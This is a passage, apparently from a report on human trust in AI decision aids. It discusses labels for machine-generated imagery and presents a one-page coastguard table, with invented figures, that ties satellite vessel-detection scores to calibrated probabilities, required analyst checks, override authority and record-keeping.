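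A reader who sees the label knows that nobody has checked the product, which matters if they would otherwise assume an analyst had. The public description does not suggest that the label includes an accuracy figure. The aircraft experiment also gives a reason not to rely on the word "machine" alone. When the adviser was extensively tested, people switched most often for a human, but when it was still under test, they switched more often for an AI. Readers might therefore trust a labelled product more or less, and test results for the image's conditions would give them a better basis for deciding how much to trust it.

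Neither NGA's announcement nor the press account mentions an evaluation of whether the course or the label changes decisions, though NGA may have published one elsewhere.

### A one-page table for the duty officer

The table below summarises the coastguard's rules on one page for the duty officer. All figures are invented. The probabilities come from the calibration formula for each band, and the responses come from the earlier cost calculations. The table covers only patrols, because the use of force needs legal authority and evidence from the scene.

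| Off-nadir angle and sea | Score | Probability of a vessel | Permitted response | Who may override | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25°, calm | 0.88 to 0.95 | 92% to 96% | Send the boat | Duty officer may hold the boat | What the crew found, or why the boat stayed |
| Up to 25°, calm | 0.30 to 0.88 | 42% to 92% | Analyst check | Head of operations may send the boat unchecked | Analyst's judgement before and after seeing the label |
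| 25° to 40°, calm | 0.30 to 0.95 | 33% to 95%, from few tests | Analyst check | Head of operations | Both judgements, and the object's confirmed identity |
| Over 40°, calm | 0.32 to 0.95 | 12% to 83% (70% at 0.90) | Analyst check, then a near-vertical image if still in doubt | Head of operations | Both judgements, and the new image's angle and result |
| Up to 25°, rough | 0.30 to 0.95 | 18% to 89% (80% at 0.90) | Analyst check | Head of operations | Both judgements, and the sea state |
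| Over 25°, rough | Any | Not tested | Analyst check or an image from a tested band | Head of operations | Reason for any patrol, and the object's confirmed identity |
| Any | Over 0.95 | Not tested | Analyst check | Head of operations | Both judgements, and the object's confirmed identity |

The page puts angle and sea state before the score because officers who start with the score may treat a 0.9 the same way in every image. For the same reason, it leaves out the model's overall accuracy of 84%. Yin and colleagues' participants responded to a single headline figure, and the 84% doesn't match the model's accuracy in any band.

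The screen should show the specific probability for each detection as a frequency, such as "about 7 in 10 detections like this are vessels". Zhang and colleagues chose similar wording because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. The workers in their study understood the figures but still made no better decisions, so the screen also shows which response to take, and an officer under pressure doesn't have to weigh the consequences again.

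The middle band has no row for sending the boat. The formula would allow it for scores above 0.92, but the accuracy figure for that band is based on only 40 test detections. An officer who saw "95%" there could easily trust it as much as a figure based on 300.

The override column accounts for officers trusting the model too little or too much. An officer who distrusts the model may hold the boat but must log a reason, so that there is a record of under-reliance. Sending the boat without a required check requires someone more senior.

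Recording the analyst's judgement before and after they see the label shows how often the label changes that judgement, and whether the change was right. The coastguard should add the running results for each band to the back of the page, with counts as well as percentages, so that analysts don't give five lucky detections more weight than 200 tested ones. The regular audits also use these results. The page leaves out explanations of individual detections because they take time to read and did not improve accuracy in the experiments above.

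None of these experiments tested a page like this one. The coastguard can test it on stored detections whose true identity is known, by giving some officers the page and others only the score, then comparing needless patrols, missed vessels and time taken between the two groups.
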